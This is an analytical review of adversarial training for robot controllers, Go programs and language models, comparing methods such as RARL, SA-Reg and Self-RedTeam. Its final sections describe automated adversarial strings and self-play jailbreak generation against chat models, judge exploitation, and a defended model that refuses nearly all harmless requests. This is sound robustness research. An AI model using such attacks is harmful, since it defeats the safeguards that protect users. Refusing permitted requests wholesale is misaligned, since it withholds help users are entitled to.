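Testing a finished agent against a strong adversary can show how robust the agent is. To find out whether the training adversary was worthwhile, researchers also have to test agents trained without one. Published comparisons have produced conflicting results.

### The original RARL comparison

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, each from a different seed, and compared RARL with ordinary TRPO. Most later studies used five or ten seeds. The table shows the return of each method's best policy without disturbances.

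| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2 | 354 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2 | 3,590 ± 7 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7 per cent better on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent better on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent worse on Swimmer and Hopper.

The best of 50 runs is a poor guide to a typical run, because it depends on the spread of the results as well as their average. If returns are normally distributed, the best run lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Two methods that both average 4,000, with standard deviations of 400 and 560, would have best policies that score about 4,900 and 5,260, a gap as large as the one on HalfCheetah. The learning curves are better evidence, since they average over all 50 policies. RARL's average was higher on all four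 tasks other than the pendulum, and its results on Hopper varied much less.

The paper reports 500 iterations for both methods on these four tasks but does not make clear what an iteration is. The table shows three possible meanings, assuming every update uses the same amount of data.

| Meaning of "500 iterations" for RARL | Protagonist's updates | Both players' updates | TRPO's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
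| 500 rounds, one update per player | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 500 rounds, ten updates per player | 5,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 500 updates, shared equally | 250 | 500 | 500 |

Under the first reading, the protagonist trains as long as the baseline, but RARL uses twice as much simulation. Under the second, the protagonist gets ten times as much training as the baseline, and that alone could explain its higher return. Under the third, RARL's results would be more impressive than they look.

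It is also unclear how fairly the two methods were tuned. Pinto and colleagues chose TRPO's settings by grid search, but they do not say whether they ran the search with ordinary training, RARL or both. Settings chosen for one method may work less well for the other.

The robustness tests changed the mass of the robot's torso (or of the pendulum), the friction, or both. RARL's returns held up better, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they were higher for most combinations of mass and friction. However, the graphs plot total return, and RARL's average on the walking robots was already higher under the original conditions, so part of its lead may not come from robustness. Dividing each policy's return by its own return at the original mass would separate robustness from ordinary performance.

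Pinto and colleagues also froze each protagonist and trained an adversary against it. RARL's protagonists did better, which the paper attributes to their training against similar adversaries. The paper gives no learning rate or training budget for the test adversaries, so they may have been far from a best response.

### A replication and a benchmark that disagree

A student replication by Virji, Alhosh and Lo, which has the same title as the original paper, supports that paper's conclusions. The students replaced TRPO with two other algorithms, PPO and Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), a more stable successor to DDPG. They used the same hyperparameters with and without the adversary. The table gives average returns over 100 undisturbed episodes, with the standard deviation between episodes.

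| Method | Inverted pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1,000 ± 0 | 4,564 ± 234 | 3,262 ± 9 |
| TD3 with RARL | 1,000 ± 0 | 5,122 ± 154 | 3,436 ± 5 |
| PPO | 977 ± 100 | 668 ± 111 | 705 ± 260 |
| PPO with RARL | 1,000 ± 0 | 686 ± 437 | 1,879 ± 969 |

The PPO results are weak evidence because the baseline's returns were low. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent had a return of 7,117 on HalfCheetah, more than ten times the baseline's return here. An adversary that improves a barely trained agent may not improve a well-trained one. Virji, Alhosh and Lo attribute the cases where RARL had a large spread or only matched the baseline to insufficient tuning, but poor tuning could equally explain the baseline's low returns.

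The TD3 baseline is much stronger, so RARL's gains of 12 per cent on HalfCheetah and 5 per cent on Hopper are stronger evidence for the method. But extra data could have contributed to these gains. In the pseudocode, both players' training blocks add experience to what appears to be one shared store. If the code works this way, the protagonist also learns from experience collected in the adversary's blocks. The replication does not report block lengths, so readers cannot calculate how much data this adds.

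RARL's protagonists also matched or beat the baselines when the robot's mass changed or random forces pushed it. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the researchers allowed only forces with a backward component, because a forward push would raise the reward. Random forces are a much weaker test than a trained adversary, and the learning curves average only five runs. The replication makes it more likely that RARL's gains extend beyond TRPO, but it cannot establish how large they are.

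Glossop (2022) found less favourable results in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*. She compared PPO, Soft Actor-Critic, RARL and RAP, the population method, on balancing a pole on a moving cart. She applied white noise, steps, impulses, and sawtooth and triangle waves as a force on the pole, as a change to the cart's driving force and as an error in the observations.

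PPO most often had the highest score. RARL and Soft Actor-Critic came next, each beating the other on some tests, while RAP was often less stable than either. When a constant force suddenly altered the protagonist's action, PPO's score held steady up to 5 newtons, while the other methods began to fail at much weaker forces. RARL scored highest under white noise on actions and under weak sawtooth forces on the pole. Without disturbances, the four methods performed about equally well.

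Inadequate tuning could explain much of this result. Glossop describes adjusting the range of test disturbances by hand but does not mention tuning the training methods. RARL has more settings than PPO, so untuned defaults are likely to hurt it more. She also does not give the adversary's force limit or update ratio, so readers cannot tell whether the adversary was too weak to help or so strong that it held the protagonist back.

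The scoring also complicates the comparison because each score depends on how many steps pass before the pole falls. Glossop points out that Soft Actor-Critic sometimes scored higher because it failed quickly. Each score uses 25 test episodes, which capture variation between episodes but not between training seeds, so a second set of trained controllers might rank differently.

Cart-pole may also be too simple for an adversary to help much. In 2017, RARL and TRPO tied in average return on the similar pendulum task without disturbances, although RARL coped better with changes in mass. RARL's average return without disturbances was higher on the other four tasks, which involve more complex robots. The cart-pole benchmark is therefore good evidence that RARL with untuned settings offers no consistent advantage on a simple task, but it does not contradict the results on the more complex robots.

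### Average and worst-case performance

Some comparisons disagree because they measure different things. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite, tests agents in changed versions of the simulator and reports both average and worst-case performance. Its methods include ordinary TD3, domain randomisation, RARL and M2TD3, a max-min version of TD3. RARL had better worst-case performance than TD3 but worse average performance in most environments, the exception being a task in which a humanoid stands up.

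From the same data, a designer could therefore prefer RARL for a robot that must survive the worst conditions, or TD3 if typical conditions matter more. Glossop compared averages over episodes at each disturbance strength, which may have hidden an advantage in rare bad cases.

Domain randomisation, which has no second learner to tune, also improved on TD3's worst-case performance, and it beat the robust methods on HalfCheetah. *RRLS* cautions against definitive rankings because the variance was high.

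Its normalisation can exaggerate differences too. If v is a method's score, the benchmark reports

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

so TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 if it does better. Suppose TD3 has a return of 3,000 and M2TD3 has 3,050. A method with 2,900 then scores −2, although it is only 3 per cent below TD3.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a wider choice of tests, with more than 60 tasks and disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and the environment. Its experiments do not include RARL. They compare ATLA with two other robust methods on two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and lifting an object. One of these methods, RSC, kept its reward steadier than ATLA did. In the door task, the distance to the door and the height of its handle vary together. ATLA trains for small errors in observations, and its protection did not carry over well to this different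 kind of change. The comparison does not show whether ATLA improved on ordinary training, because it includes no ordinarily trained agent.

The simplest way to prepare an agent without an adversary is to add random noise during training, but the results also conflict here. On HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues found that PPO lost performance faster under noise if it had trained without any. On cart-pole, Glossop found that PPO and RAP usually did best when they had trained without noise, even in tests with noise. Extending PPO's noisy training from 1 million to 2 million steps made its performance worse. She suggests that the network may have been too small to learn both the cart-pole and the noise.

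Comparing methods in shared code would remove one source of disagreement. *RobustRLlib* (2026) implements RARL with PPO and TRPO, and domain randomisation with PPO and Soft Actor-Critic, in one library. Researchers can therefore compare RARL with domain randomisation using PPO as the learner in both.

### How penalty methods replace the adversary

Other methods protect against false observations by adding a penalty to the protagonist's training objective. The simulator runs undisturbed, so every environment step trains the protagonist.

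These methods have to determine how far a false observation could shift the protagonist's actions. Convex relaxation calculates a limit on this shift. It starts with the permitted range of each observation and works through the network layer by layer to find a range that is certain to contain each output. The true range may be narrower, but no false observation within the permitted ranges can push an output outside the calculated one.

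SA-Reg, which two research groups proposed independently, penalises the largest possible change in the policy at each state. For a policy that draws each action from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the penalty is approximately

½ Σᵢ (largest shift in the mean of action i)² / σᵢ²

Suppose a robot normally applies an average torque of 0.4, false observations could shift that average to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and σ is 0.2. The largest shift is 0.3, so the penalty is ½ × 0.09 / 0.04, or 1.125. If training narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.125.

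In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues prove a bound that links this penalty to the return. If r_max is the largest reward in absolute value and D is the average distance between the policy's normal and attacked action probabilities (total variation, from 0 to 1), then

nominal return − worst-case return ≤ 2 r_max D / (1 − γ)²

The discounted return lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so the left-hand side cannot exceed 2 r_max/(1 − γ). The bound therefore adds information only if D is below 1 − γ, which is 1 per cent when γ = 0.99. It explains why reducing the penalty should help, but it rarely guarantees a useful level of robustness.

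SA-Reg treats all states alike, whether a wrong action there loses one reward or causes a fall. Radial accounts for the value of actions. For each action in the training data, it assumes that the attack makes a good action as unlikely as possible and a bad one as likely as possible. PPO then trains on these pessimistic probabilities, which may overstate the danger because one false observation cannot always do both.

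WocaR-RL looks further ahead by training a second critic to estimate the return under attack. Its training target is

y = r + γ min Q(s′, a′)

where the minimum covers only the actions that a false observation could cause. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the reachable actions have worst-case values of 80 and 60, the target is 60.4. An action worth 30 would not affect the target if no permitted observation could lead to it. The second critic needs no extra environment steps, but it has a learning rate of its own and must keep up with the changing protagonist. WocaR-RL therefore keeps part of the budget problem that an adversary creates.

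Advis, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, uses importance sampling to estimate the return under attack from ordinary trajectories. It weights each trajectory by how much more or less likely its actions would be under Radial's pessimistic policy:

weight = product over steps of (probability under attack / probability when recorded)

If an attack would make the recorded action 20 per cent less likely at each of three steps, the trajectory's weight is 0.8³, or 0.51. Over 1,000 steps, a reduction of only 1 per cent at each step gives a weight of about 0.00004, so the trajectory contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Advis limits this problem by estimating returns over short windows and raising the perturbation limit gradually during training. It then penalises either a low estimated return or a large drop from the ordinary return. Andam and colleagues tried three versions of the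 penalty, and none was best on every robot, so the version of the penalty is another choice to tune.

### Six methods under the same attacks

The table gives nominal returns and the lowest returns found with the large attacker grid from the previous section. SA-ATLA is the original ATLA, and PA-ATLA trains with PA-AD adversaries.

| Method | HalfCheetah, nominal | HalfCheetah, lowest | Hopper, nominal | Hopper, lowest | Walker2d, nominal | Walker2d, lowest |
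|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, SA-Reg, Radial and Advis did far better under attack than either method with a trained adversary. On Hopper, however, SA-ATLA and Radial were almost equal, and on Walker2d PA-ATLA's lowest return was four times SA-Reg's. PA-ATLA beat SA-Reg there under each of the three attacks, so its lead did not depend only on having trained against PA-AD.

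Advis's lowest return under these attacks was higher than any other method's on all three robots, though it beat Radial by only 83 points on HalfCheetah. However, Andam and colleagues designed Advis and chose its settings by its performance under the same attacks. Its nominal return was also lower than SA-Reg's, by 2 per cent on HalfCheetah and about a quarter on Hopper and Walker2d.

The ranking on Walker2d is less certain because returns varied widely between episodes. SA-Reg's lowest result was 401 ± 2,097 and PA-ATLA's was 1,624 ± 1,286, given as the interquartile mean and the standard deviation across episodes. An agent that scores 400 in 80 per cent of episodes and 5,600 in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 2,080, close to SA-Reg's figures, but an ordinary mean of 1,440. SA-Reg may therefore have walked well in a sizeable minority of episodes,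 and the two agents' average returns could be closer than their interquartile means.

The tested agents do not include ordinary PPO, so the results are enough to rank the robust methods but not to show how much protection SA-ATLA gained from its adversary.

### What the adversary adds to training time

Andam and colleagues write that all methods trained for the same 2 million steps. Their pseudocode for ATLA counts the protagonist's and adversary's steps separately and lets each reach 2 million, so an ATLA agent seems to have had 4 million steps in total, compared with 2 million for the penalty methods. By this count, ATLA's protagonist had as many steps as the penalty methods' agents, so a lack of protagonist training cannot explain ATLA's low returns. If the totals had been equal, its protagonist would have had only half as many steps as those agents.

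The training times on HalfCheetah, in hours, fit this reading.

| Method | Collecting data | Updating networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Advis | 0.41 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| SA-Reg | 0.38 | 1.80 | 2.19 |
| Radial | 0.38 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| WocaR-RL | 0.38 | 2.10 | 2.49 |
| SA-ATLA | 0.77 | 1.73 | 2.53 |
| PA-ATLA | 2.83 | 1.73 | 4.57 |

SA-ATLA took twice as long as SA-Reg to collect data, and its network updates took almost twice as long as PPO's. Its total time was still only 16 per cent longer than SA-Reg's, because SA-Reg's penalty requires extra calculation in every update. So a learned adversary need not take much longer than a penalty on a fast simulator, but doubling the number of steps would matter far more on a real robot, where collecting data is the slow part.

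PA-ATLA was much slower, probably because it calculates a false observation from the protagonist's network at every attacked step. The row for Advis uses a batch size close to that of the other methods. With larger batches and five parallel simulators instead of two, Advis took 0.87 hours, less than ordinary PPO. That difference comes partly from the parallel set-up, so it should not count as an advantage of the method.

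ATLA's training schedule may also have reduced its performance. The adversary always trained at the full perturbation limit, but the protagonist faced a limit that rose from zero to its full value over the first 1.5 million steps, or 75 per cent of training. During that period, the protagonist trained against an adversary that had learned to make larger changes than the limit allowed. Andam and colleagues consider the gradual increase important for convergence, although the original ATLA code did not use it.

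The adversary's learning rates and entropy bonus were tuned, but the adversary and protagonist always took turns training on batches of equal length. The comparison therefore shows how ATLA performs only at an update ratio of one. A better-trained adversary might have produced a more robust protagonist, but the experiment did not test this.

### Settings that change the ranking

Earlier work had combined SA-Reg with the other methods, but the main study tested each method separately. The companion paper by Andam and colleagues tested two of these combinations with the same attacks. The table gives the lowest returns.

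| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

With SA-Reg added, WocaR-RL went from last place on HalfCheetah to ahead of Advis. Both older methods also had roughly twice Advis's lowest return on Walker2d, though Advis kept its lead on Hopper. Neither paper tests ATLA with SA-Reg, but the companion paper notes that adding this penalty to methods with trained adversaries has consistently made them more robust. Some of ATLA's deficit on HalfCheetah may therefore come from lacking the penalty rather than from using an adversary.

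Errors in code can have similar effects. SA-Reg can use gradient steps instead of convex relaxation to search for the worst false observation. The search starts at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to get started. Andam and colleagues found that the original code made this noise far too small early in training, and that later methods built on the same code had the same error. They also found that Radial's code used a different objective from the published one. Older comparisons may therefore have used weaker or different versions of the published methods.

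Penalty methods can also be sensitive to their own settings. RaC, the companion paper's family of methods, adjusts the penalty weight automatically, but a person still chooses the largest acceptable loss of return under attack. The table shows returns under the Robust Sarsa attack for three values of this limit.

| Method and robot | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
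| RaC-SA, Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A tolerance of 20 per cent works well on all three robots, giving at most 8 per cent less return than separate tuning. A poor choice can greatly reduce the return, as when RaC-Radial's fell from 4,680 to 888 on HalfCheetah. Methods without an adversary therefore still need tuning, although a single tolerance that suits three robots is easier to manage than an adversary's learning rate, force limit and update ratio.

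The underlying learning algorithm can also reverse a ranking. With PPO on Walker2d, SA-Reg had a higher return than Radial under the Robust Sarsa attack, 803 against 543. When Andam and colleagues replaced PPO with A3C, an older policy-gradient method, Radial had the higher return, 1,726 against 714. The RARL comparisons use TRPO, TD3 and PPO, so some of their disagreement may also be due to the learning algorithm.

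The size of a method's lead also depends on the perturbation limit at test time. On Hopper, under the Robust Sarsa attack with a limit of 0.05, Advis had a return of 2,006 and SA-Reg had 1,366. At a limit of 0.1, the returns were 1,116 and 1,079, a negligible difference given standard deviations of about 500.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the 2026 studies cover only attacks on observations, whereas RARL trains against forces and its tests change forces, mass and friction. A penalty that keeps actions steady when observations are slightly wrong may not help a robot recover from a push. It could even hinder recovery if the robot must react sharply to a small change in posture. SA-Reg's large lead over ATLA on HalfCheetah is therefore no reason to expect it to beat RARL when friction is low.

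## Adversary budgets in games and language models

In the robot experiments so far, the adversary's training budget was usually comparable to the protagonist's. Game-playing programs and language models have had far more training, so an adversary may have only a small fraction of the protagonist's budget. Studies of both have measured how much robustness the extra training provides.

### Short-trained adversaries in robot games

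Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries against simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play zero-sum games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs. These robots, the protagonists, had trained by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million environment steps. Each adversary trained against a frozen protagonist for 20 million steps, 1.5 to 3 per cent of the protagonist's budget.

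In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversary, playing as the blocker, won 86 per cent of episodes without ever standing up, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of episodes against the same adversary. The adversary had therefore learned to confuse the runner, which apparently takes much less training than learning to block.

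A small training budget was not always enough to produce a strong adversary. In sumo between humanoid robots, the adversaries won 62 and 45 per cent of episodes against two of the three protagonists, less than the best normal opponents did. They did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a protagonist is easier to confuse when more of the numbers it observes describe the adversary's body. The humanoids observed 24 such numbers and the four-legged robots observed 15.

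The figure of 3 per cent excludes the training steps used for tuning. Gleave and colleagues chose the adversary's learning rate, batch size and three other settings partly by a random search of 100 samples on two games. If each sample trained for 20 million steps on one game, the search used 2 billion steps, more than any protagonist's training. But the researchers used the chosen settings for every game, so the search's steps are shared among many adversaries. They also kept these settings when training the protagonists to defend themselves, because a second search for that task gave similar results.

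Training the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this. But newly trained adversaries won at least as often against the retrained runners as the first adversary had against the original one. They won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it, so the defence may have removed one weakness and left another.

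An informal follow-up on the same game repeated the rounds of attack and defence, with exponentially longer blocks of training for each player. The length of the blocks did not correlate with the runner's robustness. With one adversary, the advantage swung between the players, and adding a normal blocker to the runner's training reduced the swings. With five adversaries and a normal blocker, the runner generally lost, perhaps because a network of the same size was trained against six opponents. The final policies also formed weak cycles, in which each one beat the next, so an adversary from a later round was not necessarily stronger overall.

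### What it costs to beat a Go program

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The amount of search, measured in visits per move, is a second budget that the protagonist uses during play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) measures training compute in GPU-days (days on one Nvidia V100 processor). The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule restricting when it could pass its turn.

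The second adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72 per cent when KataGo used 10 million. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is strong enough to beat the best human players. Amateurs could beat this adversary, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo without becoming a stronger player.

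The 14 per cent share depends on an estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. That share implies about 15,900 GPU-days, but a later paper by some of the same researchers gives 21,681 for the same network, which lowers the adversary's share to 10 per cent. Differences of a few percentage points between such shares therefore mean little.

The adversary also needed a curriculum. It started from random weights against a weakened opponent, an early version of KataGo without search, and moved on to later versions and more search whenever its win rate passed a threshold. This is the reverse of the curricula for robots, which weaken the adversary until the protagonist can cope.

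### Three defences for Go

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. Five months later, the adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo with this defence and two others. One used nine rounds of alternating attack and defence training, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. All three remained beatable. In the table, the compute share includes any earlier training that the adversary inherited.

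| Protagonist | Visits per move | Adversary's compute relative to protagonist's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
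| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Some adversaries inherited most of their training. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo had 3,671 GPU-days of training, but only 293 of them were new, less than 1 per cent of KataGo's total. The transformer's adversary inherited 2,223 GPU-days from the original attack and added about 410, while the transformer itself had trained for only 563.

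In the nine rounds, both players continued from their previous weights. The protagonist played 18 per cent of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary then trained until it won most games at a set amount of search or reached a compute limit. Under these rules, the adversaries used 18 times as much compute as the protagonists, a far more uneven split than in any of the robot experiments.

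Each protagonist soon won more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained with, and the last one also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the adversary trained after the final defence round still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The defence also somewhat weakened ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66 per cent of games against the protagonist produced by the nine rounds.

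Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary without exposing it to the intermediate protagonists. It started from an early checkpoint of the original attack rather than from scratch. After 1,401 GPU-days in total, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at high levels of search. The nine rounds therefore increased the compute needed to attack a protagonist that searches deeply, but gave little protection to one that doesn't.

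The highway adversary made the protagonist's task impossible, but a Go adversary can't, because it can only make legal moves. Training the Go adversaries heavily did not prevent the protagonist from learning. Each protagonist learned to resist the attacks it had seen, but new variants still worked. Longer defence blocks would probably have helped little, because each protagonist had already stopped improving against its adversary. Tseng and colleagues propose training adversaries with less compute, so that the protagonist can meet many more of them. They did not test other divisions of compute, so the factor of 18 may not be the best.

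### Settings that changed the strength of Go adversaries

More compute did not reliably produce a stronger adversary. Two adversaries that started from the same weights played the December 2023 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. The one with 1,098 GPU-days of additional training won 27 per cent of games, and the one with 293 won 35 per cent, although it had trained against a different version of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the first adversary's long curriculum slowed it down and that it happened to find a strategy that was hard to improve. The two adversaries also differed in some other settings.

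The pace of the curriculum also mattered within a single run. One adversary's win rate collapsed when the researchers doubled the protagonist's search from 128 to 256 visits too early, and recovered when they went back to 128. The same adversary learned to prolong games, and 59 per cent of them hit the move limit, which wasted compute. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22 per cent, and a harsher penalty reduced it to zero.

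Defence training was also sensitive to its hyperparameters. With KataGo's default learning rate, the protagonist's playing strength fell sharply at the start of training, so Tseng and colleagues used a tenth of that rate.

During the nine rounds, three protagonists looked unusually robust because the adversaries trained against them won few games. The final adversary beat all three, even at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies.

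### Attack and defence compute in language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mainly studied language models that sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. An automated search adds a short string to each text to make the model misclassify it. The search has no policy to train, so its budget is the number of search iterations. To defend the model, the researchers alternated between searching for successful attacks and training the model on them.

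The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another with less than a fiftieth as many parameters. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to become robust.

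Howe and colleagues then compared the growth of the two budgets. Let D be the compute spent on defence training and A the attack compute needed to reach a fixed success rate, here 2 per cent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a straight line of slope s means

A = cD^s

for some constant c. If s = 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double its own. If s = 0.5, the attacker needs only 41 per cent more, so when both sides double their compute, attacks succeed more often. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size. The slope describes only how the costs grow, and an attack can be much cheaper or more expensive than the defence at any slope.

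The curves for larger models were higher, meaning that attackers needed more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses their data to estimate the total compute a defence needs, including the search for attacks. The target is an attack success rate of at most 10 per cent, with ordinary accuracy within 2 percentage points of its starting value. The test attack runs for 128 iterations, while the training attack grows from 8 to 64. No model of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack that tries random strings. Random interference also gave less protection than a learned adversary in the racing experiments.

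The schedule for lengthening the attack makes model sizes harder to compare. To keep compute similar, the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attack became eight times longer over each run. A large model that did badly might have needed a slower increase in attack length, more rounds or both.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the risk of a successful attack against the compute the attacker uses. The tests of finished robot controllers did not include such a curve. In the paper's tests of three chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger size alone did not consistently improve robustness.

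### Training a language model against itself

The attacks in those studies search for each string separately. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an adversary that learns a policy for writing prompts. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the adversary, then answers the rewritten request as the protagonist. A separate judge model decides whether the request and the answer were each harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The protagonist earns reward for avoiding harmful answers and for refusing only harmful requests, and the adversary receives the opposite reward.

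Both roles share one set of weights, and every update combines data from both. The adversary therefore has no network or learning rate of its own, and the usual update ratio does not apply. Researchers could still change how much data comes from each role. Liu and colleagues rescaled each role's learning signal separately and found this critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, the table compares co-training to reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset of attacks. The first three columns show how often adversarial prompts from three benchmarks produced harmful answers. The last shows how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

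| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Co-trained adversary | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, with example answers | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Co-trained adversary, with example answers | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

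Without the example answers, co-training roughly halved the success of WildJailbreak prompts compared with fixed attacks. But it also used 50 per cent more training samples and took 44 to 48 per cent longer, which could explain some of the gain. The versions with example answers, which preserve the quality of ordinary conversation, are a fairer comparison. On a model with 8 billion parameters, training took almost the same time with co-training (3 hours 32 minutes) as without it (3 hours 35 minutes). The co-trained version was still safer on all three benchmarks in the table, and the two were about equal on a fourth, DAN, at 10.6 and 10.4 per cent.

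The fixed attacks came from a dataset, so the experiment changes both the source of the attacks and whether they adapt. This leaves open how much of the benefit comes from the adversary's continued adaptation. Training an adversary first, freezing it and then training the protagonist against it would show this.

Liu and colleagues tested the reverse case, an adversary that trains against a frozen protagonist. It kept a high success rate, but 86 per cent of its attacks eventually relied on a single tactic. With co-training, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. An adversary that repeats one successful tactic is still useful for testing a finished model, but it gives a protagonist little variety to practise on.

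Training scores were misleading here too. The protagonist trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to them, but did worse on the separate benchmarks than the co-trained protagonist, whose training score rose more slowly.

The researchers also tested their models with three methods that adapt an attack to the model's answers. Co-training lowered the success rates against the 14-billion-parameter model from 76 to 66 per cent, from 22 to 11 per cent and from 17 to 10.5 per cent. The co-trained models were safer but still far from secure, especially against the first method, which attacks over several turns of conversation. In these tests, the researchers did not train a new adversary by reinforcement learning against the finished model, a test that Go programs failed even after beating every earlier adversary.

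### How text changes the problem

A single number can limit how much an adversary perturbs a robot, but no single number measures how far a rewritten request has moved from the original. Howe and colleagues limited the length of the added string to 10 or 25 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Self-RedTeam sets no hard limit, but rewards the adversary for keeping the original request's harmful or harmless intent and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model. If the penalty is very strong, extra updates may barely change the adversary, so the penalty's weight could matter as much as the training budget. The penalty methods for robots have no direct equivalent for free text.

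Because of pretraining, a language model can already answer requests and write prompts before adversarial training begins, so delaying the adversary should matter less than it does for a new robot controller. However, counting only new updates greatly understates how much training either role has had, as it does for the Go adversary that needed just 293 new GPU-days.

The judge can mistake a safe answer for a harmful one, a kind of error that doesn't arise when a simulator records whether a robot fell. An adversary with a large budget might learn to exploit these mistakes and teach the protagonist to avoid good answers. Liu and colleagues found no sign that their gains depended on one judge. Replacing the training judge with a newer one improved 8 of 11 safety measures, and the models also did better in tests with other judges. These checks do not show what would happen if the adversary trained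 for much longer.

A model can also appear perfectly robust by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues tested another defence, LLM-LAT, that almost eliminated harmful answers, but one 8-billion-parameter model with this defence answered only 0.4 per cent of harmless requests, down from 92.4 per cent. Choosing settings only for safety could lead to the same result. To avoid this, Self-RedTeam includes harmless requests and penalises unnecessary refusals, and the size of that penalty is another setting.

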